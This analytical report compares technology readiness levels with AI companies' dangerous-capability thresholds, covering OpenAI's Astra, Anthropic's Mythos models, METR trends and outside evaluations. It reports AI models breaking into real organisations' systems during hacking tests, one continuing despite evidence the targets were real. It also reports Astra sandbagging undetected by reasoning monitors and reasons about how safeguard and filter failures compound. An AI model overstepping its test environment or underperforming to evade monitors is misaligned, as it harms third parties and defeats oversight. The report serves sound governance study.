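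4. Bring out the best the model can do (elicitation). Testers use the highest settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. If the company plans to publish the model's weights (its trained numbers), they should also fine-tune it, as an attacker could.
5. Make a judgement. An internal Safety Advisory Group considers the test results along with any other evidence and makes a recommendation. The company's leaders then decide.
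6. Put safeguards in place. A High model needs them before release. A Critical model needs them even during development.

Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. It began monitoring every Astra run that used software tools and kept many other runs on hold until they met stricter security rules, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had already paused some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. By then, Astra had found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into a working attack. OpenAI released the model on 3 September,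 with tighter limits on its most advanced cyber functions.

OpenAI's response was less strict than its framework, which requires the company to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI held back its largest training run until 28 August but continued smaller ones under tighter controls. The company could argue that the rating was still uncertain for most of August. In 2025, it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but in mid-August 2026 it still described the update as future work.

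### Biosafety levels and what replaced them

Anthropic modelled its first policy, in September 2023, on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. At level 1, people handle microbes that don't normally make healthy adults ill, and basic precautions are enough. At level 4, they handle viruses such as Ebola, often in full-body suits with their own air supply.

Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs) also matched precautions to danger. ASL-1 was for harmless systems, such as a chess program. ASL-2 was for the language models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but offered little that a search engine couldn't. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Anthropic planned to define the higher levels later. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research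 centre GovAI, recounts that Anthropic also committed to pause if it couldn't put the next level's protections in place in time.

The biosafety analogy is imperfect because biologists usually know which germ they have before they choose a laboratory, and its danger changes little from year to year. A developer has to test a model to learn what it can do, and may find out more after release. Biologists also classify germs and laboratories separately, whereas Anthropic used "ASL" for both models and safeguards until 2024, when it limited the term to safeguards. Another reason for moving away from a ladder of levels, according to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

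Version 3.4 of the policy, in force since July 2026, has four thresholds. A model crosses one of them if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic must then keep up protections at least as strong as ASL-3, including programs that screen requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model. The other three thresholds cover novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems that organisations rely on heavily, and automated research. None of the four is specifically for cyberattacks.

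The largest change came in February 2026, with version 3.0. Anthropic separated what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and no longer promises to meet the industry standard alone. It replaced fixed lists of future controls with a requirement for a strong argument that the risk is low. It also committed to publish a Risk Report every three to six months.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0, from September 2025, a model reaches the first cyber level when it helps with high-impact attacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Reaching that level triggers stronger security and a pre-release review of the argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. In an update to its announcement of that version, Google DeepMind (2025) reports that it added Tracked Capability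 Levels in some areas of risk in April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes the new levels and a tougher security standard, but finds the new section on governance thin.

The three companies don't track the same dangers. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in 2025, a few months before Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation. OpenAI also tracks an ability closely only if someone can describe a plausible route to severe harm and measure progress along it. An unplanned ability can therefore have a threshold, but only if someone has thought of the danger. Similarly, a function gets a TRL only if it is listed in the readiness file.

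### The two scales side by side

| | Technology readiness level | Dangerous-capability threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What is rated | How far people have demonstrated a technology for a stated use | What a model could do, or help someone do |
| Who wants the level to rise | The developer, and usually the sponsor | Few people, because crossing it brings cost and delay |
| What moves it | A successful test in a more realistic setting | A new model, or better tools and prompts for an old one |
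| Evidence accepted | Records of the item working | Benchmarks, expert trials and other substitutes for the harm |
| How often it is reviewed | At programme milestones | Before major releases, with regular reports in between |
| What happens in doubt | The lower level stands | The developer acts as if the model had crossed |

Incentives explain much of the rest. A readiness reviewer mainly guards against the kind of optimism that the John Deere manager described. An AI company may be just as keen for its model to do well in general, but a dangerous rating can delay the product, so a threshold reviewer has to watch for weak tests and for readings of the results that understate the danger. The incentives are sometimes mixed, because security firms want a model that can find flaws in their own software, and OpenAI gives selected defenders access to abilities that it withholds from the public.

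Evidence that an AI has crossed a dangerous-capability threshold can never be as direct as the evidence in a readiness assessment. A solar panel reaches level 9 by powering a satellite, but the equivalent proof of a hazardous ability would be a successful attack. Assessors have to use substitutes, such as hacking a copy of a system or doing harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. They must then judge how closely the substitute resembles a real attack, which is the same problem as defining a "relevant environment" in a readiness assessment.

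Thresholds also need a fixed baseline, because uplift means improvement over what people could do without the model. For its High biological threshold, OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. A moving baseline would hide gradual change. If each of five successive models made an attacker 20% more effective than the one before, each step would look small, but together they would make the attacker about 2.5 times as effective (1.2⁵).

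### Weakest part or best attempt

A readiness reviewer gives a system the level of its weakest part, which protects a buyer who needs every part to work. Someone assessing a hazard should look for the set-up in which the model does best, since an attacker will look for it too and one working set-up is enough to harm a victim. Neither rule is more rigorous than the other.

However, a hazard assessor can't ignore weak steps altogether, because an attack may fail at any one of them. Suppose an assessor rates a model from 1 to 5 on each step of an imaginary attack:

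| Set-up | Finding a flaw | Writing the exploit | Delivering it | Weakest step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Debugging tools and many attempts | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, with a criminal who delivers it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

For each set-up, the weakest step limits the attack. But the attacker can choose the set-up, so the hazard is the highest number in the last column:

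hazard = max over set-ups of (min over steps)

The answer is 4, but a reviewer who rated the model only as the company normally supplies it would have stopped at 1. The last row matters because a model that can't complete the whole task can still be dangerous, since attackers can do some of the work themselves.

The same test result can justify opposite conclusions. Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in 30% of the programs it examines. It is not ready for a defender who needs to find every serious flaw, but it may be more than good enough for a criminal who needs only one way in and can try many targets.

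The second reversal concerns doubt. Vasquez and colleagues tell assessors who hesitate between two readiness levels to choose the lower. Hazard assessors should choose the higher, and simple arithmetic shows why. Let p be the probability that severe harm follows if the company adds no safeguards, H the size of that harm, r the share of it that safeguards would prevent, and C their cost, including delay. Safeguards are worth having if

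p × r × H > C.

Suppose the harm would be $100 billion, and safeguards costing $1 billion would prevent half of it. The safeguards are then worth having whenever the probability of the harm is above 2%, so a company doesn't need to think the danger likely before it acts. OpenAI's decision in August 2026 followed this pattern, as did Anthropic's earlier decision on biology. OpenAI's framework also supports this approach, because it treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

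Companies don't always treat a model as having crossed a threshold when they are unsure. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, which crossing the threshold would have required in some form. This seems a sensible compromise when the safeguard is a report, but it would be less reassuring if the safeguard were protection against theft.

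Rounding up has drawbacks. OpenAI warned users that Astra's extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems. If developers treated every model as dangerous, the threshold would no longer distinguish between models. The rule works best where the possible harm is very large and the first safeguards impose a fairly small burden.

### How soon a yearly rating expires

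METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its mostly software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on its newer, harder tasks.

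At that rate there are 12 / 3.6, or about 3.3, doublings in a year, and 2³·³ is about 10. The best model at the end of the year could therefore handle tasks ten times as long as the best model at the start. If the best current model is below a threshold by a factor of m, a later model will reach it after

3.6 × log₂ m months.

Suppose that an attack would take a skilled person 100 hours, and that models improve at such attacks at the rate METR found. Starting from 27 hours, they would reach 100 hours in about seven months, so a reassuring yearly rating would be out of date well before the next review. The rating would stay valid for the full year only if the model started at about a tenth of the threshold or lower.

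Even at Anthropic's interval of three to six months, time horizons can grow by a factor of 1.8 to 3.2 between reports, so its policy also requires a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. A rating can also become outdated without a new model, because better tools can greatly raise an existing model's scores, as they did for software repairs.

These calculations are rough. METR's tasks are mostly about software, so its doubling time may not apply to biology, and an attacker may need a success rate much higher or lower than 50%. The trend could also slow. But even if the true doubling time were twice as long, the best time horizon would more than triple in a year, which is much faster than most readiness reviews were designed to handle.

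### Are safeguards a better fit for readiness levels?

Developers build safeguards on purpose, so a readiness scale might suit them even if it doesn't suit the abilities they guard against. None of the three companies rates its safeguards this way, and the levels suggested here are only illustrative.

A sandbox is a sealed-off computing environment that stops a model from reaching the internet. Engineers know what it should do and can test it in stages. Nobody should rely on an untested sandbox, so rounding its readiness level down is right again. A program that screens out dangerous requests could be at level 4 when it works on sample prompts, level 6 when testers attack a realistic copy of the product, and level 7 when a small group of real customers is using it.

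Such ratings would help with a complaint in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance. A TRL would at least record what testers had demonstrated, and where. The setting matters because OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes different protections for research, internal use and public release. Retrospective tests led OpenAI to believe that the protections on its public products would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but the agents were running a research test, where those protections evidently did not apply. A high TRL for the public product would therefore have been accurate but would not have helped Hugging Face.

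Layered safeguards are harder to rate. The weakest-part rule doesn't suit them, because if one layer fails, another may still stop the attack. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick Astra into helping with cyberattacks, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, so 8.5% got through. Suppose a separate filter misses 10% of attacks. If the two fail independently, only 0.85% of attacks pass both (0.085 × 0.10). If the tricks that fool the model also tend to fool the filter, the figure could be as high as 8.5%. Ariane 5's backup unit failed in this way, because it had the same design error as the main unit.

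Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has an independent 0.85% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once, unless the company notices and closes the account. As with the Space Shuttle, a level 9 rating would hide this failure rate. The rating would also go out of date as attackers learned, as happened with SHA-1.

Some safeguards depend on how the model itself behaves. Refusals, for example, are learned in training. Another safeguard is to monitor the reasoning that a model writes down before it answers, which works only if the reasoning reveals what the model is doing. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra's release, reported that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose in an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors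 noticing. This could happen even if the monitors were no worse than before, because the model had changed.

NASA's heritage rule would handle this well, because it would require a monitor to requalify for its level with every new model. With that rule, a readiness scale suits sandboxes, network barriers and access controls, and could be useful for filters and monitors. It suits trained behaviour less well, because engineers can specify how a model should behave without knowing exactly what it has learned. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes a similar difficulty. The company would like to support each large training run with a structured safety argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, but expects this to be harder for AI because of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

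### Objections to thresholds

Words such as "significantly" and "meaningful" leave developers a lot of room for interpretation, and Anthropic has found it hard to be more exact. One way to cross its threshold for automated research is for AI to double the rate of AI progress. If computing power and better methods normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). The company clarified this definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July. It decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI sped research up but other factors slowed it down enough to leave overall progress unchanged, and it conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

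Fixed tests would make AI thresholds less vague, but Anthropic stopped relying on them in 2024 because they could miss new risks or raise alarms too early. Readiness levels also contain vague terms, such as "relevant environment", whose meaning is disputed. Vague wording does less harm when someone independent interprets it, but AI thresholds often have no independent interpreter.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy approve each Risk Report. OpenAI's leaders can reject their safety group's advice. The outside analysis of Google DeepMind's framework finds that the framework relies on internal judgement with little external accountability. Outsiders can't easily check even who does the work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputed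 this, saying the team remained.

Companies sometimes reach conclusions inconvenient for them. OpenAI delayed Astra, and Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports errors in training, monitoring, evaluation and security during the development of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic also disclosed in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and using the best answer. But outsiders learn about such problems mainly when the company chooses to report them.

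Outside review is growing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November 2026 that the company was letting four organisations, including METR, examine its models and safeguards from the inside, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Under Anthropic's policy, its oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, can now request an external review of a Risk Report. Without such a request, the policy requires a review only if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out important information. GAO's guide to readiness assessment is simpler and stronger on this point because it calls for an independent team from the start.

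Competition puts pressure on thresholds, as it rarely does on TRLs. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. It must first confirm the release, then judge that relaxing won't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others carried on, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace. This is a reasonable concern, but any company can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

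Anthropic tries to deal with this by making some promises conditional. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as long as necessary to contain catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will match them or wait until it can. These promises are better than none, but Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

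Tests also become less useful as models improve. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While taking the new version, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. A perfect score is still a useful warning that the company should look harder, but it doesn't show how far above the threshold a model is. Once every new model gets full marks, assessors can't use the test to show that any of them is below the threshold. They then depend more on expert opinion, which Anthropic has called "more subjective than we would like".

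### Pacing AI by how well it predicts text

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed a different kind of threshold. AI companies would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and would raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the suggested yardstick is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and the idea of using it came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

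To calculate it, testers give a model a passage and record the probability it assigned to each fragment that actually came next. For N fragments with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

Suppose a model gives four fragments the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4), or 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

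One clear advantage of perplexity over the thresholds in the companies' frameworks is that nobody has to think of a harm first. Predicting text well draws on many skills, so a fall in perplexity could be a sign of new abilities that nobody has tested. Perplexity also changes gradually, unlike the score on an all-or-nothing test. But because it reflects many skills at once, it doesn't show which abilities have improved or whether any of them is dangerous. A company couldn't use it to choose between a filter for biology questions and better protection against hacking.

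Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. He also thought it would be easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning.

His last point matters especially for hazardous abilities. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a limit on perplexity would leave companies free to improve the skills that an autonomous attack requires. They could also meet the limit by making a model worse at predicting the chosen passages without weakening its useful skills.

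Training computation is not an easy substitute. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent gains, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A limit on computation could miss such models.

These objections rule out perplexity as the only limit. A large drop in perplexity could still be used to trigger wider testing, because a model that predicts text much better than its predecessor has probably gained some abilities nobody has thought to look for.

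## Claude Mythos Preview: hacking ability and the dispute over its origin

AI companies already knew to test for hacking ability, but it still jumped from one Claude model to the next. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them. On 7 April it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general model so good at both finding and exploiting flaws that the company withheld it from the public. Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model to do this. If so, exploit writing is a side-effect ability, and anyone who gave it a technology readiness level (TRL) would be rating something nobody set out to build.

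### What Anthropic reported

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about a month of tests at Anthropic. When users directed it to, the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look overnight for a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete working exploit by morning.

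The sharpest comparison with Opus 4.6 used flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in the JavaScript engine of its Firefox browser, which runs the code in web pages. Opus 4.6 had turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and gained partial control in another 29 attempts.

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the test consists of 250 trials, so the model's 181 successes amount to a success rate of 72%. Almost all of them relied on the same two flaws, although the model exploited four in all, compared with one for Opus 4.6. The test runs Firefox's engine without the sandbox and other defences that protect real users. It therefore shows that Mythos Preview could reliably exploit a promising flaw, but not that it could take over an ordinary user's browser 72% of the time.

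Anthropic also grades crashes on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash (tier 1) to complete control over what a program does next (tier 5). Carlini and colleagues ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in roughly a thousand open-source projects. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 1 between 150 and 175 times, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, roughly twice as many as either earlier model, and a handful at tiers 3 and 4. It also reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs, which neither earlier model did. Grading partial success can give warning of a jump like this, but one tier 3 crash per model was a weak warning.

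Carlini and colleagues explain the ability as "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", the same gains that made the model better at fixing flaws.

Through a programme called Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected companies and open-source developers, who could use the model to secure their own software. It restricted access because of what the model had done in tests. Anthropic notes that its safety policy, which has no threshold specifically for cyberattacks, did not require the restriction.

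At the time, outsiders could check little of this. More than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched, so Anthropic kept the details secret. Anthropic hired security professionals to review 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of cases their severity rating exactly matched the model's.

### What outsiders found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Mythos Preview on hacking puzzles and on simulated networks. The model solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. In a harder test, it had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that this would take people 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had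 completed it. Mythos Preview finished an average of 22 steps, while Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

The simulated network was easier to attack than most real ones because it had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of an industrial control system. The version that Anthropic gave its partners later completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

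Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried to measure the size of the jump. It combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. If the trend had continued, a model this strong would have appeared around November 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

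Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 was as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI attributes this view partly to tests of an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and partly to benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum.

University researchers had meanwhile built harder benchmarks. In *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report Mythos Preview's results on two of them. One uses 41 repaired flaws in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chrome browser, with the engine's standard defences switched on. Mythos Preview gained complete control of the engine through 21 of the flaws. No other model run in the same way managed this, though one did so twice with a private set-up. In a browser, such control would extend only to a single tab, not the whole computer. The other benchmark has 898 flaws in a wide range of software,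 with defences off and a limit of two hours per flaw. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157, and Opus 4.6 on 15. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, although the academics who built the Chrome benchmark checked its records.

The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Project Glasswing, and Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on the search. The security start-up AISLE claims that even some small, freely available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased.

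Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw in curl, a widely used program for transferring data, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. But developers had already audited curl heavily and searched it with several AI tools, so there may have been few flaws left to find. The result does suggest that earlier tools were good at this work, and Epoch AI agrees. It thinks Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws is that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at judging which flaws are serious.

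### Two accounts of the ability's origin

In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), the AI researcher Beren Millidge offers a different explanation. He suspects that Mythos was the first model to be seriously trained on cyberattacks with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success. He calls the idea highly speculative and says he has no inside information.

Millidge first argues that hacking suits this kind of training well. Writing an attack is hard, but a computer can easily check whether it worked, so the reward is simple to calculate. Free software provides an enormous supply of practice targets. Anthropic already had the equipment for training models on programming tasks, and its safety tests had given it experience building hacking exercises. Millidge also points to Mythos Preview's scores, which rose enormously in hacking, substantially in programming and less in most other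 areas. In his experience, a spike in one skill usually comes from training aimed at that skill, whereas a larger model tends to improve modestly at everything.

A model that is strong in general but has had no training in cyberattacks should write exploits nearly as well as Mythos if Anthropic's account is right, and far worse if Millidge's is. Millidge also expects that existing open models could reach a level similar to Mythos's with the right training, and that this would probably happen within a year.

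Anthropic released something close to the model needed for this test in July 2026. In Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company says that it "intentionally avoided training" Opus 5 on cyber tasks, as it had with the previous model, Opus 4.8. On many general tests Opus 5 is about as good as Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. These are the results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5:

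| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash ladder, programs with any graded crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Crash ladder, programs at the top tier | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Working Firefox exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| Complete exploits of Chrome's engine in 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 wrote six times as many working Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had kept cyber tasks out of the training of both. This is good evidence that a spike in exploit writing can be a side effect, without targeted training. AISI's results are consistent with this. Opus 5 completed the 32-step network attack in 8 of 10 attempts, and AISI judged it about as capable as the two Mythos models at attacking small, weakly defended networks.

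Opus 5 matched Mythos 5 at causing crashes but was well behind at turning them into exploits. On the Firefox test, it closed 55% of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 ((131 − 22) / (221 − 22) = 0.55). The same calculation gives 75% for Chrome's engine and 31% for the top of the crash ladder. Something other than general ability seems to help Mythos 5 with exploits. Training on cyberattacks would explain its lead, but so might a larger network. Opus 5 costs half as much to use as the public version of Mythos 5, which suggests that it is cheaper to run and possibly smaller.

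The comparison may also make Opus 5 look better than it is. Its training data run to May 2026, after Mozilla had fixed the Firefox flaws, and include material generated by other AI models. If some of that material discussed the flaws or came from Mythos Preview, Opus 5 could have learned hacking skills from it.

Anthropic evidently thinks training choices can affect this ability. When it released Opus 4.7 in April, it said it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities during training. Its statements about the Opus models don't reveal what Mythos Preview practised on, and "not explicitly trained" is compatible with many kinds of training. A developer might reward a model for repairing flaws and check each repair by attacking the program again. A model could also learn hacking by accident if it were rewarded for a task it finished by getting around a restriction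 in its training environment.

Most likely, general progress produced much of the ability, and something particular to the Mythos models, possibly targeted training, added to their skill with exploits. This explanation is closer to Anthropic's account than to Millidge's, but only for the part of the ability that Opus 5 also has.

Anthropic could settle most of the dispute by showing an independent auditor the list of training tasks and the exploit scores of copies saved during training. Anthropic's account would look right if the scores rose while the model was practising ordinary programming, and Millidge's would look right if they rose only after hacking tasks were added. A cleaner experiment would be to train two copies of a model identically, except that only one practised cyberattacks. That would be very expensive for a leading model but feasible for a small one. The deadline for Millidge's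 prediction that other models will catch up is April 2027.

Whether some of the assumptions behind TRLs hold here depends on who is right about the ability's origin. If Millidge is right, people specified the function and could have tested it in stages, so a TRL suits exploit writing about as well as it suits any other skill that engineers train into a program. If Anthropic is right, nobody specified the function, and the only stages were the tiers of a scale that testers had built to watch for danger.

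Whichever account of the ability's origin is right, it is unsafe to assume that a low level means "not yet usable". Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview, its next model after Opus 4.6, available to its own staff on 24 February 2026. In March, the company wrote that Opus 4.6 was much weaker at exploiting flaws than at finding them. An outside reviewer who rated AI exploit writing that month would have had only the older models to assess.

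### Rating exploit writing

No organisation has published a readiness level for AI exploit writing. The ratings below are this report's own, and apply the unified scale of Vasquez and colleagues to the evidence from before and after Mythos Preview. The scale bases a starting level on the most realistic setting in which something has worked. Caps for known defects can then lower that level.

The Firefox test falls between two starting levels. It uses real flaws in a real browser engine, which suggests level 5 (validation on real, representative data), but it leaves out the browser's other defences, which suggests level 4 (components working together in a controlled setting). When the level is in doubt, the lower one applies, so both models, which passed the test at least twice, get a 4.

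Other evidence from April 2026 could raise Mythos Preview to level 5, because the model took complete control of ten real, fully patched programs. Its results on AISI's simulated network might justify level 6 (demonstration as part of a larger workflow). But AISI had built weaknesses into that network for the model to find, so a cautious assessor would stay at 5.

| Evidence | Success | Level with no caps | Level if the missing target caps it at 4 |
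|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Firefox test | 2 in several hundred | 4 | 4 |
| Mythos Preview, Firefox test | 181 in 250 | 4 | 4 |
| Mythos Preview, all April evidence | Also ten fully patched programs | 5 | 4 |

The success rate on the Firefox test rose roughly a hundredfold, while the level rose by one at most. A strict assessor might call two successes in several hundred attempts only a proof of principle and give Opus 4.6 a 3, but the rise would still be small. The starting level depends on where something has worked, and the two models worked in much the same place. The higher success rate matters a great deal to an attacker but has no effect on the level.

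The last column applies the scale's cap for an undefined target. An assessor who believed Anthropic's account could apply that cap, and the two models would then get the same level. An assessor who believed Millidge's account would have no reason to apply it, so Mythos Preview would stay at 5. The level would then depend on what the developer had intended, even though that makes no difference to someone whose computer is attacked.

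The assessor might instead rate Mythos Preview as the product Anthropic described, a general model for programming, research and office work, in which case exploit writing would have no readiness level.

A supporter of the scale could answer that TRLs were never meant to measure success rates, and that assessors should report a success rate alongside the level. That would help, but people deciding whether to release a model like this would then look mainly at the success rate, and the level would add little.

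Coarse scales designed for AI can have the same weakness. Anthropic uses two tiers of cyber risk to decide which protections a model needs before a broad release. Models in the lower tier give meaningful help with known kinds of attack but need people for large operations, while models in the upper tier carry out whole operations by themselves and develop new methods of attack. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 puts the model in the lower tier, although it was better at hacking than any other model the company had tested. Because its test scores were high, Anthropic added extra filters to the public version, called Fable 5. On the Chrome benchmark, these filters flagged 407 of 410 runs.

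### When the test environment was real

These ratings assume that testers know which environment they are using. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The same outside company built all four tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. These incidents are separate from the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents and an incident AISI reported from its own testing of Mythos 5.

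In the most serious of Anthropic's four cases, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to reach a real security company's database. In another case, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled its fictional target's. An internal research model broke into outside accounts but stopped when it worked out that they were real. When Anthropic reran that case from various points, the model usually continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck. Anthropic had switched off its usual cyber safeguards for all these tests, as is standard practice.

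In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September after a fuller investigation. Mythos 5 had plenty of evidence that it was on the real internet, and making that evidence clearer did not meaningfully change its behaviour until the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious. It has also asked METR to investigate independently.

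For a TRL, the setting matters more than the model's reasoning. The testers thought they were using a relevant environment, but the configuration error made it an operational one. On a literal reading of the unified scale, Mythos 5's attack could count as level 7, a prototype working in the operational environment, though no responsible assessor would have arranged that demonstration.

Moving from one environment to the other also cost nothing. A solar panel can't get from a vacuum chamber into orbit by mistake, and the expense of a launch gives managers a point to review the evidence and decide. For a model that can use a computer, one wrong network setting may be enough to let it out of its test environment, and nobody may notice for months.

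The fourth incident shows how long that can take. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task. Anthropic found the record only in August. In the meantime, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded at writing exploits by itself. Both findings can be true, because an intruder can get in through a weak password or a careless setting without a new exploit. But a reviewer who rated the model's hacking ability in March from the exploit tests alone would have given it a low level, even though an early version had already broken into real systems.

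These incidents create a problem for future tests. AISI plans to build simulated networks that are actively monitored and respond to intrusions as staff would, because undefended networks no longer separate the best models from the rest. More realistic tests should give better evidence about attacks on real organisations, but they also make it harder for a model to tell a simulated network from a real one. Testers therefore need to prove that the environment is sealed before they start, and keep checking while the model runs.

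## Biological risk: test scores, precautionary safeguards and laboratory trials

Tests of biological risk cannot get as close to reality as hacking tests, in which one wrong network setting can turn a simulation into a real attack. Nobody can responsibly ask people to make a weapon to see whether a model helps them, so assessors use written questions, plans on paper and harmless laboratory work. These methods have produced very different results. In early 2025, a leading model outscored most virologists on a written test. That summer, novices with access to such models completed a set of laboratory tasks no more often than novices without access.

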